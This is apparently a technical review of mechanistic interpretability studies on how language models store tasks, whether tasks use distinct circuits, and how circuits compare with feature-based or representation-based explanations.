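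If H2 affected H3 in the same way under both tasks, the average of the two maps should predict about as well as the current task's map. The current task's map had a 53.6% lower squared error than the average in Gemma, but only 5.0% lower in Qwen. It also predicted poorly in Qwen, where its error was only 19% lower than the error from predicting no change, compared with 82% lower in Gemma. The edit therefore seems to change the influence of H2 on H3 considerably in Gemma, but the evidence from Qwen is weak.

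In a further experiment, the researchers fine-tuned both models on graph tasks, asked whether two particular arrows were both present, and added the same vector to H2 in two contexts. The vector represents changing one arrow from absent to present, which can affect the correct answer only if the other arrow is already there. When the other arrow was present, the squared response of H3 was 1.40 times as large in Gemma and 1.53 times as large in Qwen. But the effect was not consistent across arrows. After subtracting the results for scrambled vectors, it was positive for one arrow in Gemma and slightly negative for the other.

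This is a clean test of whether influence depends on context, because H2 changes by the same amount each time. But the question stays the same and only a fact differs, so the test doesn't show that a task representation caused the change in influence.

Mohapatra and Bassett's experiments are strong evidence that a task changes the content that shared heads process. In Gemma, they are also reasonable evidence that the task changes how those heads influence each other. They provide little evidence that different heads become active, because most of the measurements follow a few heads chosen in advance. The edit covers several token positions and every dimension of the residual stream, so its success does not show that the model stores the task in one small place.

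### Testing a condition and choosing an answer

A prompt can also contain a conditional rule. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) gave models the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", followed by eight examples and a new number. To answer, a model has to test the condition and then choose the matching word. The researchers wanted to know whether these are separate stages.

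Changing the number from 7 to 3 changes both the truth of the condition and the answer, so ordinary patching can't easily separate the two. Thavarasa and Sukumar therefore also used prompts with a swapped rule, in which numbers greater than 5 give "cat". They copied the last token's vector from such a prompt, one layer at a time, into a run with the original rule and a number greater than 5, where the normal answer is "dog".

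| Prompt that supplies the vector | Its own answer | Result if the vector carries the truth value | Result if it carries the answer word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule, condition false | cat | cat | cat |
| Swapped rule, condition true | cat | dog | cat |
| Swapped rule, condition false | dog | cat | dog |

The last two rows distinguish the possibilities. For example, if a vector from the last prompt carries only the information that the condition is false, the model applies the original rule still in its own prompt and answers "cat". The correct answer to the prompt that supplied the vector is "dog".

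In Gemma-3-4B with English prompts, patching at layers 20 to 22 transferred the truth value almost every time, while patching from layer 23 onward transferred the answer word. Patching at the number had the most effect at layers 14 and 15 and no effect by layer 20, so the model appears to test the number where it occurs and then move the result to the last token.

These results also suggest that the model applies the rule after layer 22. A patch at that layer replaces everything stored at the last token, including any information about which word goes with which outcome. The answer still follows the rule in the patched run's own prompt, so later layers must retrieve the right word from earlier positions. A truth value at the last token could guide this retrieval by changing which positions later heads attend to, but the patches do not show where those heads attend.

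### Where the two stages blur

Thavarasa and Sukumar repeated the test in three models and six languages, including Tamil and Sinhala. In 17 of the 18 combinations, they found a layer that met their criteria for carrying the truth value separately from the answer. The exception was Qwen3-8B in Tamil, which narrowly missed one threshold at the layer their rule selected but passed at an earlier layer.

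The boundary between the stages is less clear in the larger models. In Qwen3-8B, the truth value is clearest at layer 23, but the effect of a patch doesn't reliably follow the answer word until layer 30. Between those layers, patching in a false condition from a prompt with the original rule still changes the answer, but patching one in from a prompt with the swapped rule often doesn't. Gemma-3-12B has a similar transition, whose length depends on the language. During the transition, the vector may carry a mixture of the truth value and the answer word.

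The researchers also looked for a separate mechanism that chooses the answer. They patched late attention heads in groups, once to change the truth value and once to swap the rule. In Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-8B, almost the same heads had the largest effects in both cases. The method was less reliable in Gemma-3-12B. Patching all the late heads there recovered only 9% of the effect, although patching a selected group of ten recovered 58%.

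A small subspace of the residual stream, trained to switch the answer between "dog" and "cat", worked perfectly on new prompts with those words but succeeded at most 1.3% of the time with "fox" and "owl". In Gemma-3-4B, the same subspace worked almost perfectly for "dog" and "cat" when the rule was in Tamil or Chinese. Training on two pairs of words at once did not produce a subspace that worked for "fox" and "owl" either.

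Thavarasa and Sukumar conclude that the test is modular but that, under their probes, the choice of answer is not. Their evidence is much stronger for the first conclusion. They trained the subspace at the first layer where patches reliably follow the answer word, and the model has largely made its choice by then. A subspace at that layer probably encodes the chosen word, so its failure with new words is weak evidence about how the model made the choice. A general mechanism could still operate through the attention scores of the heads that retrieve the word.

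The overlap between heads is evidence against the idea that different components become active when the rule or condition changes. It fits better with the same heads receiving different content, such as the separate truth value. It is still unclear whether that value also changes how much earlier positions influence these heads. Measuring how strongly the heads attend to "dog" and "cat" in the written rule, before and after a patch that changes only the truth value, would help settle this.

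## Whether a task has its own circuit

If a stored task selects a circuit, different tasks should use different circuits, and different examples of one task should use much the same circuit. Researchers have tested both expectations by finding circuits for whole sets of prompts and comparing the circuits.

### Two tasks that share most of their heads

Critics of early circuit research objected that explaining how a model does one artificial task reveals little about the rest of the model. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) responded in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* by comparing two tasks in GPT-2 medium. The first was indirect object identification, the task with Mary and John that Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 small. In the second, the prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model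 has to give the colour of one of them.

Together, the two circuits contain 32 attention heads, 25 of which are in both. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word, and mover heads later copy one of the candidate answers. The circuits differ in how they guide the mover heads. In the name task, three inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, and a negative mover head lowers that name's logit. In the colour task, three other heads collect information about the object in the question and steer the mover heads towards its colour.

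GPT-2 medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly, although it always named one of the three listed colours. The inhibition heads were active on these prompts but spread their attention over all the colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced the inhibition heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The researchers had to specify which colours were wrong, so the model could not have made this correction by itself. But changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5% and made the mover heads attend less to the wrong colours, so the inhibition heads can play the same role for colours as they do for names.

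Merullo's team took this as a sign that models may solve many tasks with fairly few general-purpose parts. Overlap is weak evidence for this, because two tasks may share a component that every task needs. The comparison also excludes the MLP blocks, which the researchers left free to respond to each patch.

### Measuring consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested how much circuits recur within a task and differ between tasks. The tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false expressions, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. They used five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, each with at most 4 billion parameters.

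For each example $i$, they estimated the effect of patching every attention head and MLP block and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit $C_i$. The task circuit $S$ consists of the components that appear in at least half of the 1,000 example circuits. They measured consistency as the average share of an example's circuit that the task circuit covers:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

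Suppose three examples have the circuits {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, C, E}. The task circuit is {A, B, C}. It covers all of the first example's circuit and two thirds of each of the others, so reuse is 78%.

To measure specificity, they set a circuit's outputs to zero and recorded the loss of accuracy. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the loss on task $A$, in percentage points, after removing the circuit of task $B$. With six tasks, the specificity gap of task $A$ is

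$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \ne A} \Delta_A^B$$

If removing the addition circuit lowers the addition score by 60 points, and removing the other circuits lowers it by 58 points on average, the gap is 2 points.

They repeated the experiment with individual MLP neurons as units, and with a second attribution method, relevance patching, which freezes the model's nonlinear parts as Arora and colleagues did.

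| Units | Attribution method | Median reuse | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and blocks recur across examples, but removing another task's circuit does nearly as much damage as removing the task's own. With neuron circuits, removing the task's own does much more damage than removing another task's, although these circuits rarely recur across examples. Replacing outputs with averages instead of zeros gave similar differences in damage.

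Part of the result for whole components follows from their size. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks and 208 attention heads, so the top 10% is about 24 components. For addition, nearly all 24 were MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 22, so such circuits will look consistent and unspecific whatever the tasks are. Removing almost every MLP block would presumably also ruin performance on any task, which would make the gap zero.

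The same problem affects the control that Li and Subramani use to show that a circuit matters. They compare removing the circuit with removing a random set that should contain as many MLP blocks, all from outside the circuit. For addition in Gemma 2 2B, only two MLP blocks are outside the circuit.

This objection is weaker for the Llama and Qwen models, where attention heads make up at least 44% of every task circuit. The average gaps in these three models were −0.6, 0.2 and 2.7 points with integrated gradients. With relevance patching, they ranged from −1.0 to 1.1 points, and only the Gemma models had large gaps, of about 13 points each. Circuits that include almost every MLP block therefore do not fully explain the low specificity of whole components.

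In another experiment, the researchers removed only the components that two tasks do not share. Removing the components exclusive to addition reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. For the remaining five tasks, removing the exclusive components damaged other tasks about as much as their own, or more. This experiment used a stricter task circuit, containing only components present in every example, so a component could count as exclusive to one task even if it appeared in 999 of the 1,000 examples of the other. The test may therefore understate how specific the differences are.

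### Why neurons and features rarely recur

An example's neuron circuit in this study contains roughly 23,000 to 35,000 neurons. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 to reproduce subject-verb agreement in a larger model, so most of the neurons in these circuits may contribute little and vary from example to example by chance. Reuse was also far lower for neurons than for components when the circuits contained only the top 1%, but 1% is still more than 2,000 neurons. Removing the few neurons that do recur reduced accuracy more than removing random neurons did, by an average of 49% of the original accuracy.

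Li and Subramani tested whether learned features recur more often than neurons, using SAE latents from the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. Average reuse was 17.3% for latents and 9.4% for neurons in the same model, compared with at least 91% for components on every task. As a share of the original accuracy, the specificity gap was 28.3% for latents and 29.7% for neurons. The latent circuits were much smaller, averaging 226 units compared with 2,242 for neurons. Features therefore gave a more compact description, but only a slightly more consistent one. The SAEs failed to capture up to 53% of the variance in a layer, and removing latents left that part of the activation in place.

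The results for indirect object identification suggest one reason features recur so little. When the researchers removed the 256 latents shared by at least half the examples, accuracy stayed at 100%, but when they removed each example's own top latents, the probability of the correct name fell sharply. They conclude that the shared latents encode the sentence template, and that the latents selecting the name differ between examples.

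Low reuse of features across examples is weak evidence that a model solves each example differently. Reuse would also be low if the same heads moved different names. The latents for "Mary" would matter in one sentence and those for "Alice" in another, even though the model used the same procedure for both.

### Language, facts and arithmetic

Neuroscientists have found evidence that the human brain processes language in areas that contribute little to arithmetic or other reasoning. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle looked for a similar division in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025). They used ten tasks. Five, called "formal", test grammar and word knowledge, such as making a verb agree with its subject. The other five, called "functional", use language for something else, such as recalling a capital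 city or tracking which box contains an apple.

For each task, they selected the smallest set of top-scoring edges that reproduced at least 85% of the model's performance. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the Jaccard similarity of their edges. They also ran the circuit of task $B$ on prompts for task $A$, with values from a corrupted prompt passing along all other edges. If $m$ is the full model's score on task $A$, $m_\varnothing$ is its score on the corrupted prompt and $m_{A \leftarrow B}$ is the score with only $B$'s edges intact, the cross-task faithfulness is

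$$F(A, B) = \frac{m_{A \leftarrow B} - m_\varnothing}{m - m_\varnothing}$$

A value of 1 means that the circuit for $B$ performs task $A$ as well as the full model does.

| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

The overlaps are low but mostly well above chance, and formal tasks overlap with each other only slightly more than with functional ones. The highest overlap was 0.43, between naming a country's capital and naming the country a capital belongs to. Differences in circuit size also limit the overlap. The subject-verb circuit contained 0.71% of the model's edges on average and the circuit for coloured objects 3.00%, so two circuits of those sizes could not overlap by more than 0.24.

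Cross-task faithfulness separates the groups more clearly. When Hanna and colleagues clustered the tasks by which circuits could perform them, all the formal tasks formed one group. They consider this measure important because it weights edges by how much they matter, whereas overlap counts all edges equally. But the median is only 0.11, so a typical formal circuit recovers about a tenth of the performance on another formal task, which is weak evidence for a general language circuit.

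*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) used more closely matched tasks in five models. The models were given expressions such as 2 * 1 + 3, in digits or in words, and asked either to calculate the result or to rewrite the expression in the other form. The paper reports similar circuits for calculating with digits and with words, but different circuits for calculating and rewriting. It also reports largely separate circuits for grammar and arithmetic, even when both tasks involved working out how a phrase or expression is grouped.

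Giving a model different tasks on the same expression is a useful test of circuit selection because the content stays the same. However, in their main experiments Kisako and colleagues evaluated only the first token of each answer. When a model spells out 2 * 1 + 3, that token is "two", which depends only on the first number, whereas calculating the expression's value requires all three numbers and both operators. The circuits could therefore differ because the tasks use different parts of the expression.

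### Why the results can all be true

Li and Subramani's finding that circuits are not specific to tasks seems to conflict with the evidence for separate circuits, but both could be true of the same model. For example, two tasks might need different attention heads but the same MLP block.

| Intervention | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A and M | Fails | Fails |
| Remove B and M | Fails | Fails |
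| Keep only A and M | Works | Fails |
| Keep only B and M | Fails | Works |

Removing either circuit breaks both tasks, so the specificity gap is zero. But each circuit can perform only its own task, so cross-task faithfulness is also zero. Removing A alone would harm only task 1, so removing the components exclusive to each circuit is a better test of whether two tasks use different parts.

Many components like M do seem to exist in real models. Hanna and colleagues found every MLP block in the circuits of all ten tasks. Two tasks can still use different edges between the same components. One task might use the edges from block 1 to block 3 and from block 2 to block 4, while another uses those from block 1 to block 4 and from block 2 to block 3. The two tasks would then share all four blocks but none of these edges.

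Shared components may do work that many tasks need, such as copying a word or looking up what a token means, a possibility Li and Subramani take seriously. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six task circuits contained the same 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of these heads attends mostly to the start of the text, and the other two attend to the relevant tokens whatever the task. If these components are general-purpose, the circuits' low specificity is a property of the model rather than a failure of the search. A stored task would then have to select something finer than a set of heads and MLP blocks, such as particular neurons or connections.

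### When one task has several circuits

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed two tasks to show that averaging over prompts can combine different mechanisms in one circuit. They gave Llama 3.1 8B equal numbers of addition prompts and questions about which object is in a given box. The circuits found for each task separately did not transfer to the other task. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit had 0.12 on addition.

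A circuit found from the mixture still worked for both tasks. On addition, its faithfulness was 0.92, the same as the addition circuit's. On the box task, it was 0.70, compared with 0.60 for the box circuit. Each of the three circuits contained 5% of the model's edges, and 98% of the mixed circuit's edges were in at least one of the other two. High faithfulness on a set of prompts is therefore not evidence that the model handles them all the same way.

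Rai and colleagues then made variants of four tasks that kept the rule the same but changed the syntax, complexity or subject matter. For example, they put sentences in the passive voice, added a third person to them or replaced names with letters. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit was less faithful on the new variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than sampling noise could explain. The table combines results from three models.

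| Task | Both directions work | One direction works | Neither works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The box task accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. Some of its variants differ only in the position of the object the model has to find. In Qwen2.5 7B, the circuit for finding the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own variant but only 0.27 when the model had to find the eighth. The overlap between circuits fell steadily as the positions got further apart, from 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring positions to 0.41 for the first and eighth, so there is no clear point at which one circuit ends and another begins.

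One-way transfer is weak evidence of separate mechanisms, because a harder variant may need everything an easier one needs and more. The seven pairs that failed in both directions, four of them from indirect object identification, are stronger evidence, but their median overlap was 0.45, only a little below the 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways. Most of these circuits look like versions of one another rather than independent solutions.

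Rai and colleagues suggest grouping examples by their attribution scores before searching for circuits, and treating each group as a hypothesis that its examples share a mechanism. What people call one task may be several for the model, and circuits might look more consistent once researchers separate those tasks. But if researchers define tasks by which prompts have similar circuits, each task has its own circuit by definition, so they would need to check the groups on new prompts or with a different method.

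### Alternative circuits for the same prompts

Even for one fixed set of prompts, more than one subgraph may reproduce the behaviour. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternatives with a search that gives every edge $e$ a score $l_e$ and learns which edges to keep. The kept edges have to solve the task with all the others set to zero. After finding one subgraph $R$, the researchers searched again with an added penalty for choosing the same edges:

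$$L_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

Here $E$ is the set of all edges, and $\sigma(l_e)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the edge's score.

For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, Chen's team found subgraphs of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that both favoured the correct name in every test sentence. The subgraphs shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. The team call this close to chance, although two random subgraphs of these sizes would share only about 46. In 20 searches with the penalty, 11 edges appeared in every subgraph.

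Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains many mechanisms for the task and that all of them are active in normal operation. Their results support the claim that many subgraphs can pass the test, but it is doubtful that all of them are active in normal operation. Removing the 1,158-edge subgraph from the full model leaves about 93% of the other subgraph's edges in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, which is about chance. If the other subgraph were an independent mechanism, it should have kept the model working. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to both subgraphs, or other edges interfere when only one subgraph is missing.

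The smallest subgraph they found is 86.7% accurate and has three edges, which run from the input to the first MLP block, from there to the values of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. Wang and colleagues had classified head 10.7 as a negative name mover, which lowers the logit of a name it reads. Since nothing reaches its queries or keys in this subgraph, the head should attend equally to every position. It would then lower the logit of "John", which occurs twice, more than that of "Mary", which occurs once.

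The three edges may therefore find the answer by counting names. Wang and colleagues found that the full circuit relies more on where the repeated name first appeared. If the edges do count names, a subgraph can pass an accuracy test with a different algorithm from the one the whole model mainly uses.

Removing any one of these edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. When the search could not use any of the three, it found no accurate subgraph for the whole task. It did find accurate subgraphs for each order of the names separately, which Chen's team take as evidence that no edge is essential. But separating the orders also makes the task easier. If every sentence follows the pattern "Mary and John … John", the answer is always the first name, and the model does not need to detect that a name is repeated.

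Chen and colleagues also prove, under certain assumptions, that such alternatives must exist. The main idea is that many edges each add to the correct answer's lead, and any subset that adds enough gives the same answer. For example, if ten edges each add 1 and the answer needs a lead of 3, 120 different sets of three edges would work. The full model uses all ten, so each set might be better described as part of one distributed computation than as a separate mechanism. Chen and colleagues credit a 2025 paper by Méloux and colleagues with formally studying, in simple models and tasks, whether a behaviour has a unique explanation.

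### How much depends on the search

Some of the difference between circuits comes from the criterion used to find them. When Chen and colleagues used another method and required circuits only to favour the correct answer, the two least similar circuits had an overlap of 0.064. When circuits also had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the lowest overlap was 0.340. They argue that the stricter requirement mainly preserves edges unrelated to the task. It may also exclude subgraphs that reach the right answer in a way the model doesn't.

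The circuit that ACDC finds can depend on the order in which the program tests edges. It gave different circuits when the researchers changed only the order of the heads within each layer. These circuits had 353 edges on average, of which 174 appeared in every run. Edge attribution patching also selected different edges when the prompts contained different names.

The choice of attribution method can matter more than the choice of task. In Li and Subramani's study, integrated gradients and relevance patching produced component circuits for the same task with an average overlap of 0.23. Circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56 when both came from integrated gradients. With both methods, whole components recur more than neurons but are less specific, so this difference between components and neurons is more reliable than any particular list of components.

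### The same task in different models

Merullo and colleagues found that the indirect-object circuit carried over well from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium, which had all the same types of heads. It carried over less well to models from other families. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested three models that use about 1 billion parameters per token. Xu selected heads by what they attended to. For example, a head counted as a name mover if it attended from the last token more to the correct name than to the other name. Xu then replaced the selected heads' outputs with averages. The table gives the resulting change in accuracy, in percentage points.

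| Model | Original accuracy | Without previous-token heads | Without name movers | Without S-inhibition heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | −82 | +7 | −33 |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | +6 | −17 | −32 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 58.6% | +26 | −18 | +1 |

The type of head whose removal lowered accuracy most differed from model to model. In Pythia, one head attended about 20 times as strongly to the correct name as to the other, but accuracy did not fall when Xu removed it and the next four name movers. Attending to the right word is therefore not enough evidence that a head contributes to the answer.

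These heads still appear to have some causal role. Removing Pythia's name movers and S-inhibition heads together lowered accuracy by 53 points, while removing the S-inhibition heads alone lowered it by 33. The name movers may matter only when other heads are missing, like the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

The differences between models also depend on the measure. Removing the S-inhibition heads from OLMoE hardly changed its accuracy, but reduced the correct name's lead in logits from 3.95 to 0.95.

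Xu also reports that GPT-2 small prefers the correct name in only 57% of sentences, while Wang and colleagues measured 99.3%. The prompts or the scoring must differ in some important way, so the comparison would be worth repeating with the original sentences and path patching.

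## The argument from localized representations to circuits

The findings on stored tasks suggest an argument for describing language models by their circuits:

1. A model represents its current task in a few activations.
2. These activations cause it to perform the task.
3. Later processing differs from one task to another.
4. Different circuits are the best description of that difference.
5. Therefore, circuits describe the model's computation better than features do.

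Bigoulaeva and colleagues defend something close to the four premises when they call instruction vectors circuit selectors. The argument's conclusion is more general, and someone could accept all their experimental results without accepting it.

The experiments with function vectors and task vectors support the first two premises for simple tasks. However, the transferable form of the task is not always present, and there is more evidence that the vectors are sufficient for the task than that the model needs them.

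But these premises are about a value the model stores, not what the model does with it. Suppose a pocket calculator keeps the chosen operation in a single memory cell. Finding that cell doesn't show whether addition and multiplication have separate hardware or share all of it, because changing the cell from "add" to "multiply" changes the answer in both cases.

### Where a fact is and where an edit works

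Locating information doesn't always show where to intervene, either. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the assumption that the best place to edit a fact is the layer that stores it. They located 652 facts in GPT-J by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For each fact, they added noise to the subject of the sentence, restored the MLP outputs in five neighbouring layers, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned. They then edited the facts with ROME, which changes one weight matrix in an MLP block. For example, an edit could make the model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden.

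Edits were no more successful in layers where tracing had located the fact. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. This is partly because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also predicted success poorly with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, where it explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

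Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that accumulates in others. They conclude that tracing and editing test different things: which activations carry the fact while the model runs, and where changing the weights can alter the output.

Task-vector experiments resemble both in some ways. The vector comes from the model's own activations, so the model computed it. But researchers often insert it at whichever layer works best, as Hendel and colleagues did, which may not be the layer where the model normally starts to use it.

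### Patches that open a dormant route

A patch can also work through a route that the model normally leaves idle. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen when researchers patch an activation along one direction and leave the rest of it alone. Let $v$ be a direction of length 1, and let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be its dot products with the activations $x_A$ and $x_B$ from two prompts. Patching from A into B gives

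$$x_B^{\text{patched}} = x_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v$$

Suppose the activation has two coordinates. The first differs between the prompts but doesn't affect any later component. The second is the same for both prompts but would affect later components if it changed. Prompt A gives (2, 0), prompt B gives (−2, 0), and the patch uses the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt2$. Then $p_A - p_B = 2\sqrt2$, so the patch adds (2, 2).

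| Run | Activation | What later components read |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Prompt B | (−2, 0) | 0 |
| Prompt B with A's whole activation | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Prompt B patched along $v$ | (0, 2) | 2 |

The patch can change the answer, although the first coordinate affects nothing and the second carries no information about the prompt. Copying the whole activation has no effect, which is a useful warning sign. This illusion is especially likely in MLP blocks because they usually have several times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so their output matrices map many directions to zero.

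Makelov's team used gradient descent to find such a direction in the indirect-object task. It seemed to encode the position of a name, but it was in an MLP block that contributes very little to the circuit. The team also found a direction that does encode the position and confirmed its role with further experiments. They argue that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion. That MLP block could in principle contain two directions that both carry the information and normally cancel out. Makelov's team thinks this is unlikely, because the same would have to be true of almost every MLP block between two communicating components.

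They use the same idea to explain why editing a fact can work in a layer that doesn't store it. An edit like ROME's is roughly equivalent to a one-dimensional patch, so it could also activate a dormant pathway.

Most experiments with task vectors avoid the illusion because they copy or add whole vectors. A difference between average activations is also fairly safe if it isn't rescaled, because it has almost no component in any direction where the tasks don't differ. The illusion is a bigger risk for claims that a task occupies only one or two dimensions, especially if an optimizer searched for dimensions that change the answer.

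### Does different processing mean a different circuit?

Some difference in later processing is inevitable, because a model can't produce different answers from identical activations. But the argument requires the task to change which components are active or how they influence one another, not only the content they process.

Whether circuits differ between tasks depends partly on the units used to define them. Li and Subramani's neuron circuits were more specific to each task than their circuits of heads and MLP blocks. In Mohapatra and Bassett's experiments, the same heads responded to different facts, so features describe the main difference better.

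Even if every task had its own circuit, circuits wouldn't necessarily describe the computation better than features. If a task vector helps determine which circuit the model uses, a full explanation has to include both the vector and the circuit. Which description is better also depends on the standard, since one could predict more, another could be shorter, and a third could be more useful for controlling the model.

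### The case for starting with representations

Neuroscientists have a similar disagreement about the brain. On the Sherringtonian view, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, cognition results from signals that particular neurons pass along particular connections. On the Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, the activity of a population of neurons is a point in a space, and cognition is movement through that space or a transformation from one space to another. Individual neurons and their connections make this possible but are secondary in the explanation.

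For example, monkeys can learn to report which way a cloud of dots is moving. A Sherringtonian explanation follows signals from neurons that detect motion to neurons in another area that add up the evidence until it reaches a threshold. A Hopfieldian explanation plots the activity of many neurons along two axes, one for motion strength and one for the choice, and describes the path the activity takes as the monkey decides.

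The feature framework resembles the Hopfieldian view, and the circuit framework resembles the Sherringtonian view, though neither match is exact. The Hopfieldian view also covers transformations, so a list of features would be an incomplete explanation under it. Circuits built from features have connections like those in the Sherringtonian view, but each unit they connect may involve many neurons.

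Representation engineering, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the Hopfieldian approach to language models. Researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthen or weaken them to change a model's behavior. Hendrycks, one of Zou's co-authors, defends the method with Hiscott in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay for AI Frontiers. They report that it has made models more honest and more resistant to attacks without anyone tracing a circuit.

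Hendrycks and Hiscott compare language models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. They also doubt that a short explanation could capture a model whose weights take up terabytes. If it could, they argue, a much smaller model should have been able to do the same job. They add that any explanation short enough to understand will leave out the rare cases that matter most for safety. But these objections would count equally against descriptions based on representations, because a single direction for honesty is also a very short description and will leave out rare cases too.

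They also point out that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, and take this to mean that the organization of the parts matters more than any single part. Circuit researchers can accept the observation. One would expect backup heads like those in GPT-2 small to produce this kind of redundancy, and those heads are part of a circuit.

The evidence cited from the field's track record only partly supports the argument against circuits. Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. That is a problem for one method of finding features, but a representation-first approach needs to find features as much as a circuit-first one does. A study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, is more relevant because finding the components for one task took months, and those components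 performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

Circuit researchers can reply that controlling a behaviour is different from explaining it. Adding a vector may change an answer without revealing how the model normally produces its answer, as the results on editing and dormant routes illustrate. A circuit can also show that a striking representation is only a by-product of the computation. But someone who mainly wants to change a model's behaviour may not need the explanation.

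### Do the two frameworks answer the same question?

In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) distinguish semantic from algorithmic interpretation. Semantic interpretation studies which properties a model represents and uses. Algorithmic interpretation, which includes the search for circuits, studies what operations the model performs on those representations.

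Davies and Khakzar base the distinction between semantic and algorithmic interpretation on the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for analysing a system that processes information. The highest level concerns the system's goal, the middle one its representations and algorithms, and the lowest its physical or software implementation. They place both kinds of interpretation at the middle level. For antonyms, semantic interpretation might find a vector that represents the task and another that represents "big", and algorithmic interpretation would explain how the model gets from these to "small".

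On this proposal, describing a computation takes both features and circuits, much as a sentence takes both nouns and verbs. That seems right for complete explanations, but published circuits often don't give a full algorithm. A list of attention heads shows where some processing happens but not what the operation is, which puts it closer to Marr's lowest level, implementation. The two frameworks can also compete when each is used alone to explain the same observation.

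### A grid in the activations

For example, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) arranged 16 unrelated words in a four-by-four grid and gave Llama 3.1 8B a random walk over it, such as "apple bird milk sand sun". Each word in the walk is next to the previous one on the grid, but the prompt never describes the grid. After enough steps, the model assigns most of its probability to the current word's neighbors.

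The researchers averaged each word's activations at layer 26 over its recent occurrences. They then used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Plotted along the top two directions, the 16 averages formed a slightly distorted grid. To measure the match without relying on a picture, they calculated

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

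where $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. A low value means that neighbouring words have similar activations. It reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly, which Park and colleagues take as a sign that the model learns the structure of the grid before it can make valid predictions.

They also tested whether the arrangement affects the answer by changing the current word's activation along the top two directions to match the average for another word. The model's top answer was then a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change. Matching three directions raised the rate to 68%. They describe the arrangement's causal role as partial.

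Arditi's *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026) offers a simpler explanation. Every step of the walk is between neighbours, so an induction circuit that copies whatever followed "apple" earlier will always give a valid answer without using a map.

Arditi tested this by setting the outputs of attention heads to zero. Removing the 32 strongest induction heads lowered accuracy from about 0.90 to about 0.40, and removing the 32 strongest previous-token heads instead lowered it to about 0.30. Removing 32 random heads lowered it only to about 0.85. The grid disappeared without the previous-token heads but was still visible without the induction heads, so its presence was not enough for good predictions.

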